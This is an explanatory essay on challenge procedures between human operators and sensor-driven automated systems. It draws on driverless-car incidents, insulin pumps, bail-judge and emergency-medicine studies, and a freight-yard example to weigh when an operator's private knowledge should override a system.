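# What Human Operators Know That Sensor-Driven Systems Cannot, and How to Design Challenge Procedures for Instructions

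## Why an operator may know what a system cannot

People usually supervise automated systems that act on sensor readings. Airline crews set and watch an autopilot, control-room staff help driverless cars through confusing situations, and people with type 1 diabetes wear pumps that dose insulin according to a glucose sensor. The person and the machine take in different parts of the same situation, and they sometimes reach different conclusions about what to do next. A challenge procedure sets out when one side should question the other before acting, how to put the question, and who makes the decision if the answer doesn't resolve the conflict. Most of the recorded experience comes from aviation and, more recently, driverless cars.

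### The terms

A *system* is anything automated that acts on sensor data, such as an autopilot, a driverless car or a warehouse robot. The *operator* is the person who supervises or instructs the system, and the *company* is the firm that runs it. An *instruction* is a directive to act, hold or stop that either party can give the other. For example, a control room can order a truck to move, and a collision-avoidance computer can order a pilot to climb. *Private information* is knowledge relevant to the decision that one party has and the other cannot observe.

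A *challenge* is a request that whoever issued an instruction confirm, correct or justify it before anyone carries it out. Either the system or its operator can make one. For example, a system ordered to move forward may stay where it is and ask the operator for confirmation because its scanner has detected an obstacle. An operator may ask for a new reading when her pump's alarm signals that she should take sugar.

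Either kind can go wrong. A *false challenge* questions a correct instruction, which wastes time and, after enough repetitions, makes the other party impatient. A *missed challenge* is a wrong instruction that goes through unquestioned. While a disagreement is open, the system waits in a *fallback state* that the company picks in advance, such as stopped or holding position. *Escalation* means passing an unresolved disagreement to a third party. In an *override*, one party's decision replaces the other's while they still disagree. The party with the right to prevail in a lasting disagreement has the *last word*.

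### What only the operator knows

A prediction model estimates an outcome Y from a set of features X, but Y also depends on other features, Z, that the model never receives. Researchers call these "unobservables", the term Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) use in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*. The operator's private information is whatever part of Z she knows. On a child-abuse hotline, for instance, a risk model uses administrative records, while the call worker hears the caller. In classrooms, teachers checked the software's recommendations against students' body language and sometimes set the recommendations aside.

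But according to the same paper, people often do not know which facts the model has and which it lacks, and the hotline workers asked for help with this. An operator who does not know this may stay silent about something the system badly needs, or correct for a fact the system has already taken into account.

How the operator came by her knowledge matters too, because it determines whether a better sensor would have supplied the same thing.

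Sometimes an operator knows a fact that is beyond the range of a system's sensors. On March 1, 2026, a driverless Waymo car stopped across a street in Austin while paramedics were trying to reach a mass shooting, and an ambulance had to find another way round. The paramedics were working from an emergency call. A car's cameras and microphones can pick up nearby lights and sirens, but not a shooting down the road or the route an ambulance crew has chosen. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reports that a police officer talked to the company through the car's speaker. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), an officer then drove the car into a parking garage, within two minutes of arriving. Local emergency officials said the delay did not significantly hinder the response.

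An operator may also have independent evidence that a sensor is faulty. A system with only one sensor for a quantity has little to check a plausible but false reading against. An insulin pump wearer who feels shaky while the display shows a normal level can prick her finger and measure her blood glucose directly. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes levels of automation for these pumps, from a sensor that only informs the wearer to a device she can forget for days. At every level, the wearer still has to deal with equipment failure. Working sensors can also mislead, as in the 1993 Warsaw landing accident, when the aircraft's logic did not yet register a touchdown that had already begun.

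Operators know what they plan to do before a sensor can detect the effects. Someone wearing an insulin pump, for example, knows that she is about to eat, but her sensor reading rises only after carbohydrate has entered her blood and glucose has passed from the blood into the fluid between the cells, where the sensor sits. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* notes that this lag matters most when glucose is changing fast, as it does after meals and during exercise. The algorithm then needs a large enough rise to distinguish a meal from noise. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of algorithms that cope with unannounced meals, and the average detection time in the 36 studies that gave one was about 29 minutes. MiniMed, a pump manufacturer, says the wearer may take her insulin up to 15 minutes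 before the first bite, so she can act something like three-quarters of an hour before the algorithm detects the meal. That lead is important because injected insulin acts slowly, which *The ‘Designer’ Artificial Pancreas* identifies as the main limit on fully automated systems.

Commercial pumps therefore still need the wearer to enter her meals for the best results, though the benefit of these entries is less clear than the timings suggest. Lal and colleagues report preliminary results from a trial in which adults on an open-source system announced their meals for 12 weeks and were then randomly assigned to continue or stop. Those who stopped spent 66% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 69% for those who continued. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 points better for those who stopped, which met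 the trial's criterion for non-inferiority. So a fast algorithm can make up for most of the missing information, at least in that group, which excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets. The wearer knows that a meal is coming, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that people often misestimate the carbohydrates or forget to enter them.

An operator may also know the social or legal meaning of a gesture when the system does not. A driver must stop for a police officer's raised palm, but not for the nearly identical gesture of a man hailing a friend. The difference is who makes the gesture and with what authority. An officer who directs a driverless car is instructing it, and so counts as an operator for that moment. Waymo (2024) says that its cars respond to first responders' hand signals in real time, and that the testing firm TÜV SÜD confirmed on a closed course that they recognize officers' instructions.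 But police officials in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco told the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) that the vehicles do not always respond appropriately when officers are directing traffic. Austin has logged 230 issues with driverless cars since 2023, but that total includes collisions, near misses and blocked traffic as well as ignored officers, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate for gestures.

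Understanding a situation can require interpreting the whole scene. In Los Angeles, a Waymo car drove through an armed police stop. According to InsideEVs' *'The Passenger With 0 Survival Instinct Refusing To Stop The Car'*, a trade-press report, Waymo programs its cars to detect emergency lights and sirens, but the system is not designed to interpret a suspect lying on the ground or officers aiming weapons across an intersection. Most human drivers would understand that scene even without emergency lights.

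Work on a site changes facts that the system may treat as fixed. A map shows a street or yard as it was at the last survey, but a crew can close a lane in ten minutes, and the only record may be a permit, a radio message or a word at the morning briefing. The officials who spoke to PERF said that driverless cars have trouble with irregular street closures. A British motoring website's report, *TikTok user @johnnyromano3 captures moment Waymo robotaxi is confused by traffic cop*, describes a car in a blocked lane that, according to its passenger, did not detect that it had to turn round until it reached a second officer. Waymo said the car left the lane within 90 seconds of the interaction.

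An operator may also know of causes too rare to appear in the system's data. The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, field and temperament to predict, with a probability of 0.9, that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick with the formula. It has no term for broken legs, because hardly anyone in the data had one, yet this fact outweighs everything in it. In *The Actuary’s Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) points out that the prediction problems in which Meehl found statistics superior have a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and the doctor's news is not in that data.

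Meehl's book argued that statistical methods generally predict better than expert judgement, and he did not mean the broken-leg story as a licence to overrule formulas. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, note that in the comparisons he later collected with William Grove, the human judges often had more information than the formula, yet formulas did at least as well in most of them. Extra knowledge evidently does not guarantee better decisions, which is why statistical tests of private information exist. The broken leg is a good reason to depart from the formula because a doctor can confirm it and nobody disputes its effect on an evening out. Few of the hunches that experts treat as equally good reasons meet both conditions.

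### What only the system can sense

A system may also know what an operator cannot. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) analyse two driving situations. In one, the car ahead brakes hard and a distracted driver does nothing. In the other, the driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. Sensors can cover every side at once and measure closing speed many times a second, while a driver looks in one direction at a time and needs a moment to react. Similarly, hospital software can go through hours of continuous monitoring data that nobody on the ward has time to read.

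Forces are harder still for an operator to perceive, above all from a distance. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, works through an invented warehouse. A wheeled robot arm proposes a high-speed grab of an item on a top shelf. Its depth cameras and force sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the grab will bring the stack down. The floor operator cannot read the sensor stream, and she puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. Tong scores the grab at +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is failing, so its expected value, as far as she can tell, is

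0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

and she lets it go ahead. There is nothing wrong with her arithmetic. The robot's sensor data would have moved the 30% to near certainty, but they never reached her. She holds private information of her own, namely how much she values speed against breakages, and the robot has no sensor for that.

The system's report can still be wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan include in their model a probability that the computer will judge a safe road to be unsafe, and they note that engineers tend to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers. Letting the computer collect data for longer can reduce these errors, but it leaves the driver less time to respond to a warning.

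### Why more sensors narrow the gap without closing it

When a system lacks a fact, adding a sensor often solves the problem. One study reviewed by Ibrahim and colleagues used wrist-worn motion sensors to detect eating within 5 to 6 seconds, whereas detection from glucose readings typically takes half an hour. Systems can sometimes infer people's plans as well. A model trained on the pump records of 82 people forecast their mealtimes with a sensitivity of 97.7% and about one false alarm every four days, and it still performed well for people with irregular routines. Inagaki and Sheridan describe a computer that infers a driver's intention to change lanes from how often she glances at the side mirror. Any list of what a system cannot know therefore goes out of date, and an operator who learned the list two software versions ago may be wrong about what she alone can see.

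A wrist sensor detects eating when a hand moves to the mouth, some minutes after the wearer decided to eat. A forecast based on meals that wearers logged earlier captures their habits, so it will do worst on unplanned food, such as a slice of cake. For gestures, a better camera gives a clearer image of the arm, but the system needs another source to establish whether the person has the authority to give the instruction. Holstein and colleagues add that human perceptions of this sort are hard to put into structured data without losing the context that made them useful, which is partly why models lack them.

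Duplicate sensors help with faults but can delay detection. One of the reviewed studies paired two glucose sensors and checked each against the other to separate real meals from sensor errors. It also reported the longest detection delay mentioned in the review, 58.4 minutes. Duplicates help only if they fail independently. For example, two laser scanners of the same make will both give false readings in the same fog.

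A bigger budget does not solve Meehl's problem. A designer can add a term for broken legs, but the formula will still fail when the professor has jury duty. Designers can only fit sensors for causes that someone has thought of, and the causes that do the damage tend to be the ones nobody thought of. Each new sensor also gives the system information that the operator lacks, unless the company shows her the reading and she has attention to spare for it.

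### The truck and the steam

Suppose a driverless truck moves trailers around a freight yard, detecting obstacles with a laser scanner that times reflected pulses of light. One evening it stops in front of a white cloud because the droplets scatter enough light back for the scanner to register a solid object. The operator, watching the camera feed from a control room, knows that a steam valve vents at that spot at shift change, so she orders the truck on. But neither she nor the truck's sensors can detect whether someone is standing in the steam.

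If the truck stays where it is and asks her to confirm, the system is challenging the operator, with "stopped" as the fallback state. She could likewise have challenged the system, because of the same valve, if the truck had instructed her to send a worker to clear an obstacle.

Her knowledge is good, and no sensor on the truck provides it. But it settles less than the broken leg did, because the leg determined whether the professor would go out. Knowing about the valve tells her that the white cloud is steam, but not whether anyone is inside it. The shift change that explains the steam is also when people are most likely to be walking across the yard. In the notation above, a person in the cloud belongs to the part of Z that both the operator and the system lack. Even if they pooled all their information, somebody would have to go and look, or wait for the steam to clear, to find out.

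An operator can also be plainly mistaken. The Texas Tribune reports from a preliminary federal investigation that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus in Austin in January 2026 after one of the company's remote assistance staff incorrectly told it that it could. (*Remote assistance* is information or advice that a person at a distance gives to a driverless vehicle without driving it.) In the yard, the disagreement over the cloud can turn out in four ways.

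| Who is right | What is in front of the truck | If the truck drives on | A comparable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator right, system wrong | Steam and nothing else | It passes safely; a challenge would have been a false one | A pump wearer doses for a meal that her sensor cannot yet register |
| System right, operator wrong | A trailer wrapped in white sheeting; the valve is shut tonight | It hits the trailer, after a missed challenge | The driver who changes lanes in front of a faster car, in Inagaki and Sheridan |
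| Both right about different things | Steam, as the operator believes, with a person standing in it; the way is blocked, as the truck reports, though the scanner would have reported the same without the person | It hits the person | The warehouse in Tong: the operator is right that speed is worth having, the robot's sensors that the bracket is failing |
| Both wrong | Ammonia leaking from a refrigeration line, neither solid nor steam | It drives into a toxic leak, and stopping alone would not have dealt with the leak | A pump wearer miscounts her carbohydrates while her sensor lags behind her blood |

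## Testing whether the operator's extra knowledge improves decisions

The operator in the freight yard may know about the steam valve but forget it when the truck stops, or she may remember it and send the truck into someone standing in the steam. A company that wants to know whether her knowledge is useful therefore has to answer three separate questions: whether she has information the system lacks, whether her decisions reflect it, and whether her overrides turn out better than leaving the system alone.

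### Why comparing accuracy does not work

The obvious method is to count how often the operator and the system are right. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use a small model to show why this cannot reveal whether she knows anything extra. They suppose that the outcome Y is

Y = X + U + ε₁

where X is the recorded data, U is something only the human expert sees, and ε₁ is noise that nobody can predict. An algorithm that has only X does best by predicting X. The expert sees both X and U but uses them crudely, registering only whether each is positive or negative:

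Ŷ = sign(X) + sign(U) + ε₂

Here sign(X) is +1 if X is positive and −1 if it is negative, and ε₂ stands for the expert's whims. As an example, the paper cites evidence that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.

An invented example shows how this affects accuracy. Suppose a truck finishes Y minutes late, with negative numbers meaning early. The traffic data give X as −10, −1, 1 or 10, equally often. Only the operator knows which crew is loading, and U is +1 for a slow crew and −1 for a fast one. Leaving out noise, Y is X + U, so the system, which predicts X, is always one minute off and has a mean squared error of 1. The operator's crude method predicts sign(X) + U. When X is 10 and the crew is slow, she predicts 2 minutes late, but the truck finishes 11 minutes late. Her mean squared error is 40.5, compared with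 41.5 for a colleague who uses sign(X) alone.

The informed and uninformed operators have about equally poor accuracy. But the company can recover exactly U by subtracting sign(X) from the informed operator's forecasts, and adding U to the system's forecast makes it perfect. So Meehl's comparisons, in which formulas usually matched or beat the experts, do not show that the experts knew nothing extra. An operator who beats the system may also have no private information, because the system may be badly built.

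### The swap test

Alur and colleagues propose a test, which they call ExpertTest, that looks at cases the recorded data cannot tell apart. Its null hypothesis is that once X is known, the human decision carries no further information about the outcome (in symbols, Y ⊥ Ŷ | X). The procedure is short:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the two human decisions and leave the outcomes where they are.
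3. Add up the errors in the shuffled records, using whatever measure of loss suits the task.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, and count how often the shuffled records do at least as well as the real ones. That share is, near enough, the p-value.

If the operator uses only the recorded data, chance determines which of two cases with identical data gets which decision, so swapping the decisions does no harm on average. But if she knows something more, swapping them makes her results worse.

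Suppose a yard keeps a log of truck stops, and a worker checks after each one whether the way really was blocked. The company pairs stops that had the same scanner readings. Most pairs can't show whether the operator knows more than the scanner, because her decisions or the outcomes were the same at both stops, so swapping her decisions would leave the number of errors unchanged. Suppose both differ in eight pairs, and in seven of those she held the truck at the blocked stop and sent it on at the clear one. An operator with no private information would have an even chance of getting each pair right. There would be 2⁸ = 256 equally likely results, of which one has all eight pairs right and eight have seven right. She would therefore do at least this well by chance 9 times in 256, or 3.5% of the time. (Alur and colleagues break ties at random, which would bring the figure nearer to 2%.) With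 six pairs right instead of seven, the figure would be 37 in 256, or 14%, so a single pair can turn decent evidence into weak evidence.

The coin-toss argument is exact only if the recorded data in each pair are identical. With near matches, the operator might be reacting to a small recorded difference. Alur and colleagues put an upper limit on the probability that the test wrongly finds private information at significance level α:

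α + [1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ] + 1/(K + 1)

L is the number of pairs, K is the number of shuffles, and ε measures how far the worst-matched pair departs from a fair coin. With 100 pairs and an ε of only 0.001, the middle term adds 9.5 percentage points to the limit. More pairs make the test better at detecting real knowledge, but the company must accept looser matches to get them.

A significant result means that no algorithm trained on the same recorded data, however sophisticated, can fully reproduce what went into the human decisions.

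### Emergency doctors who lose on accuracy and pass the test

Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to one of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. They can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score that runs from 0 to 23 and is based on nine recorded characteristics such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted admission as correct if the patient had an adverse outcome, meaning urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of a discharge from the emergency department. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome.

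| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Decisions that were correct | Adverse outcomes caught | Other patients correctly sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A simple cut-off on the score catches almost as many adverse outcomes as the doctors do and sends home more of the patients who don't have one. From this table alone, the doctors might seem to add nothing.

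The swap test, however, suggests that the doctors used information beyond the nine characteristics. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine, 44 pairs differed in both the decision and the outcome. In 42 of these, the doctors had admitted the patient who went on to have the adverse outcome. The p-value was below 0.001, about the lowest possible with the 1,000 shuffles used. With only 100 pairs, the doctors had admitted the right patient in five of the six such pairs and the p-value was 0.061, so a small hospital could easily have missed the effect. The extra information could plausibly come from talking with patients. For instance, a doctor can ask about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't included in the score.

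This is strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contain information missing from the score. It is much weaker evidence of how useful that information is, since it showed up in 44 of 1,000 pairs. That number is low partly because doctors who admit 86% of patients seldom treat two similar ones differently. The result also does not show that the doctors should overrule the score.

"Private" here means only "not among the nine characteristics". Some patients' prescriptions for blood thinners are in the hospital's electronic records, where a better algorithm could read them. A company that runs this test on its own operators should include everything the system records in X, or it will credit the operators with knowledge that a software change could have supplied.

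Another important limitation, according to the paper, is that the test does not account for decisions that change the outcome. Only patients who have gone home can be readmitted, and patients already in a hospital bed may be more likely to get urgent treatment. In these hospitals, a specialist usually decided on that treatment instead of the emergency doctor, so the problem is smaller but remains.

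A non-significant result proves little, because this test would almost never detect private information that is excellent but rarely relevant. Meehl's doctor, for example, knows about a broken leg on one evening in a thousand.

### When the decision is meant to change the outcome

The swap test assumes that decisions don't affect outcomes, which limits its use here because most instructions to a machine are meant to change what happens next. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to decisions that do affect outcomes, using data from Georgia State University. In a randomized trial there, some students received intensive advising supported by an algorithmic early-warning system. After six years, the programme had raised the graduation rate by 7%. That figure covers the combined effect of alerts, regular reviews and specially trained advisers, so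 it doesn't isolate what the advisers' own judgement contributed.

To study the advisers' judgement, the researchers used logs of 3,507 meetings with 424 students, in which advisers recorded which of 20 kinds of action they had taken. They paired students who had similar data at enrolment and swapped the advisers' actions within each pair. Five kinds of action were significantly related to the student's grades that term or to whether the student returned the next term, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 after correction for the number of tests. Those five made up 67% of all logged actions.

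Three of the five predicted worse grades: telling a student to make an appointment, correcting a schedule, and discussing problems with progress towards a degree. The advice may have done harm, or the advisers may have noticed that a student was in trouble before the administrative data showed it, and helped someone who would otherwise have done even worse. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of this kind alone cannot show which explanation is right. They construct two causal models that generate exactly the same data, one in which the advisers target their help expertly and one in which they do not.

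Under their definition of expert targeting, the action has to help, the adviser has to take it because of something the algorithm cannot see, and that same thing has to be the reason it helps. In their example, a student has a medical condition that makes long walks impossible, so the adviser finds her a schedule with classrooms close together. Recommending a schedule was one of the two actions that predicted that a student would return the next term. But students who already plan to return are more likely to ask for a schedule, which would produce the same correlation even if advisers had no skill.

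The advisers' written comments mention money trouble, personal circumstances and career plans, so at least some of the targeting was real. Even so, 67% is only the share of actions that might have been expert. The recorded data in the test came from enrolment, so an adviser who reacted to last term's grades, which the university also has on file, could have produced a significant result without private information.

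### Do overrides improve outcomes?

A company can't tell whether it gains by letting people overrule its system just from evidence that their decisions contain private information. It also has to know what would have happened without the override.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran an experiment at a car spare-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool, published as *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. Overall, the overrides significantly reduced profitability. Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products. A likely reason is that a growing product has a short and unrepresentative sales history, so the tool has little useful data and anything the merchant has heard is more valuable.

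Courts can't easily experiment on defendants, so *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates the comparison that an experiment would have provided. It covers 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

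Counting good and bad overrides doesn't work here, because a jailed defendant can't skip court, so nobody can observe whether a judge who detained someone against the algorithm's advice was right. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how many of the detained defendants, from none to all, would have behaved badly if released.

The researchers narrowed this range using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. For defendants at or below a given risk score, they compared each judge's release rate with the misconduct rate among the people she released. They then extended that relationship to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, which gave an estimate of misconduct for the whole group, including those whom real judges detained. This let them compare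 each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. The rates need to match because a judge may override the algorithm simply because she prefers to detain more people, which is a difference in policy rather than skill.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than they would have by tossing a coin.

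The better and worse judges handled the recorded data in much the same way and overrode the algorithm about equally often. The evidence on what separated them is only suggestive, but it points to their use of information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges became more likely to detain other defendants with low risk scores, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

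These results depend on the assumption that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law there required. The researchers checked several alternatives, including different definitions of misconduct and subgroups by race and charge, and got similar results. They could estimate what share of judges were good, but could not reliably identify them, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. A company with a dozen operators and far fewer overrides will find this even harder.

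Most of the other research that Angelova and colleagues review also finds that, on average, people don't improve decisions by overriding an algorithm or guideline. Hiring managers who overrode a recruitment algorithm often ended up with worse hires, and most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation had no measurable justification. However, doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, which may mean that experts know when a guideline doesn't fit. I would put less weight on this last finding because it shows what they did, not whether it improved their health.

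How often an operator overrides the system, whether rarely or frequently, is a poor guide to how much they know that the system doesn't. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges received an algorithmic recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, apparently because a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. An operator who seldom overrides the system may therefore have plenty of private information but be reluctant to take the blame for using it.

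### Why people misuse what they know

People with private information can still combine it badly with the system's output. They commonly average their own prediction with the algorithm's in constant proportions, whether or not they know something valuable about the case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call this naïve advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. As Schechtman and colleagues summarize the results, people rely too much on the algorithm when their own insight is more valuable, and too little when it is less valuable.

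In Meehl's example of the professor who goes to the cinema, a forecaster who always averages the formula's forecast with her own would do badly. When she knows he has a broken leg, his chance of going is roughly zero, but averaging that with the formula's 90% gives 45%. On an ordinary evening, when she has only a vague feeling that it's fifty-fifty, averaging lowers a good forecast of 90% to 70%. Giving her own judgment more weight every time would improve the broken-leg forecast but worsen the ordinary one. She needs to vary the weight according to what she knows, and later researchers have tried to word challenges in a way that prompts this.

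Another error is to count the same evidence twice, which economists call *correlation neglect*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. Two flags raise it to 83.1% if they rest on separate evidence. If both come from the same smudge on an X-ray, the probability stays at 6.5%, and a doctor who takes the agreement as confirmation will be badly overconfident.

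The paper measures the problem with an overlap coefficient, λ, which is the share of the system's evidence that the human already has. If the system draws on five cues and the operator has seen four of them herself, λ is 0.8. The strength of each source is its precision, the inverse of the variance of its errors. For an operator who knows how precise each source is but treats them as independent, the expected squared error is

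1/T + 2λτ_A/T², with T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

where τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the operator's information and τ_A that of the system's. Set τ₀ and τ_H to 1, and the operator's error on her own is 0.5. Now add a weak system with a precision of 0.5. With an overlap of 0.2, her error falls to 0.432. With an overlap of 0.8, it *rises* to 0.528, although perfect use of the same information would have brought it down slightly, to 0.493.

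Even a weak system helps the operator when the overlap is below one half, but above that it helps only if its precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), or 1.2 in the example with an overlap of 0.8. At that precision, the system is more accurate than she is and performs better alone than with her. This analysis is theoretical, assumes normally distributed errors and uses no data, so the exact thresholds matter less than the direction of the effect.

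Some evidence suggests that professionals make this mistake. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues on radiologists who used AI predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own information and failed to account for the overlap between the two. The researchers concluded that, unless somebody could correct these mistakes, it was usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

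In the freight yard, if the truck's software uses the same camera as the operator, its report and her impression of the white shape on her screen are partly the same observation. However sure she feels about the shape, it isn't separate evidence in the way that her knowledge of the valve is.

### From desk decisions to moving machines

None of the people in these studies was controlling a vehicle or a robot. The bail judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and then their part in the case was over. A remote operator may have only seconds to decide, the scene changes while she thinks, and one instruction leads to another. There is no good reason to expect that 90% of control-room staff would also do worse than their systems. Time pressure could make them worse than the judges, but much of what they know is plain fact, such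 as a valve that vents at shift change, which a colleague can check more easily than anyone can check a judge's impression of a defendant.

The methods apply here better than the numbers do, but they need some changes. Two laser scans are almost never identical, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure works poorly with so many variables. They allow a simpler version in which X is the system's own prediction. A company could pair stops at which the truck's software reported the same confidence that there was an obstacle. The test would then show whether the operator adds something to that system, rather than to any algorithm that could use the same data.

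Whether the way was blocked is a better measure than the number of collisions, because the operator's decision doesn't affect it. A truck she holds back cannot hit anything, just as a detained defendant cannot miss a court date. But a worker can still walk over and check whether the truck's way was blocked, while a court cannot check whether a detained defendant would have appeared. If the control room sends each request to whichever operator is free, the assignment is close to random, like the court's rota, so the control room can compare operators who faced similar situations.

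Sample size will often be the main obstacle. The hospitals got only 44 informative pairs out of 1,000, even though two in five patients had an adverse outcome. Operators probably order trucks into blocked paths by mistake much less often than that, so a small yard might need years to collect eight informative pairs.

Where it is safe, random assignment avoids most of these difficulties. The insulin-pump trial of unannounced meals tested this directly on a physical system by withholding the operators' private information at random. A yard could do the same with low-risk choices, such as which of two clear routes a truck should take. It would randomly follow the operator's preference on some trips and the system's on others, then compare journey times. Randomizing decisions about the steam would be unethical because the risk is too high.

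## Deciding who has the last word

Even if the swap test shows that the yard's operators know things the trucks' sensors miss, the company still has to decide what happens when an operator has answered a truck's challenge, the scanner still registers an obstacle, and the conflict is unresolved. The company should decide this before the shift starts, because there may be no time to argue about it once a truck reaches the steam.

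It seems obvious to give the last word to whoever is better informed, but who that is depends on the kind of decision, as it did for the spare-parts merchants. The yard's operator, for example, is better at judging the steam but not at judging whether someone is standing in it.

Who should have the last word also depends on the time available. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a driver can understand a dangerous situation perfectly and still run out of time to act, so it is sometimes wrong to wait for the driver even when the driver is the better judge.

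The company must also decide who is accountable for the result. If it blames the operator for every collision but lets the truck override her, she takes the blame for decisions she didn't make. If it blames her only when she overrides the truck, she will learn not to override it. The bail judges Albright studied seem to have responded to a similar incentive.

Finally, some mistakes are permanent. A truck that waited unnecessarily can set off a minute later, but a collision with a person cannot be undone.

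### The threshold for proceeding

Let p be the probability that driving on will do harm, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of waiting until someone has checked. Driving on costs pL on average, and waiting costs C for certain. Driving on is therefore the cheaper choice only when pL < C, or

p < C / L

In words, proceed only if the probability of harm is below the cost of waiting divided by the loss.

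Suppose a delay counts as a loss of 50 to the yard and hitting a person counts as a loss of 1,000,000. Stopping is then better whenever the chance of hitting someone is above 0.005%, or one in 20,000. If somebody is standing in the steam 2% of the time at shift change, driving on causes an average loss of 20,000 to avoid a loss of 50.

Now the operator looks at her camera feed and reports that there is only steam. Suppose she is good at this and misses only one person in 20. Out of 100,000 clouds, 2,000 have somebody inside, and she would send the truck into 100 of those. The other 98,000 are clear. Once she has said "go", the risk that somebody is inside is about 100 in 98,100, or 0.1%. That is about a twentieth of the risk before her report, but still 20 times too high.

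An independent check can bring the risk below the threshold. Suppose a heat sensor beside the valve misses one person in 100. It would catch 99 of the operator's 100 mistakes, leaving one mistake in about 98,000 clouds. That is a risk of 0.001%, so the truck can go. Without the sensor, the operator would have to miss no more than about one person in 400 to meet the threshold. Her confidence and seniority matter only if they change her miss rate.

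The check has to be independent. A colleague who looks at the same camera feed will mostly miss the same people, so his agreement leaves the risk close to 0.1%.

The rule is only as reliable as the values chosen for C and L. If the company puts the loss at 10,000,000, the threshold drops to 0.0005% and even the heat sensor isn't enough. If instead a ship is about to leave without its cargo and waiting costs 2,000, the threshold rises to 0.2% and the operator's word is enough. A tight schedule can therefore create a safety risk without anyone deciding to accept it. A company can guard against this by setting C and L itself, rather than leaving them to an operator with a queue of trucks on her screen.

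### Why either party may stop the truck but both must agree to move it

The same example supports letting either the operator or the sensor stop the truck, and requiring both to agree before it drives on. With the error rates above, the truck would drive into one occupied cloud per 100,000 clouds, compared with 119 if either party's go-ahead were enough.

A second veto causes more needless waiting. Suppose the operator and the sensor each hold the truck at one clear cloud in ten. The operator alone would cause 9,800 needless waits, and the two together would cause 18,620. The extra 8,820 waits would cost 441,000, but the second veto would prevent 99 collisions, which would have cost 99 million. The second veto would still be worthwhile if the error rates were far worse.

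But each added veto makes needless stops more frequent. Ten independent checks, each with the same 10% false alarm rate, would hold the truck at 65% of clear clouds, and the staff would soon look for ways around them.

The arrangement also depends on a safe place to stop. The driverless car that stopped across a street in Austin was in nobody's way until an ambulance needed to get through. If waiting can do harm of its own, with probability q and loss M, the rule becomes

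p < (C + qM) / L

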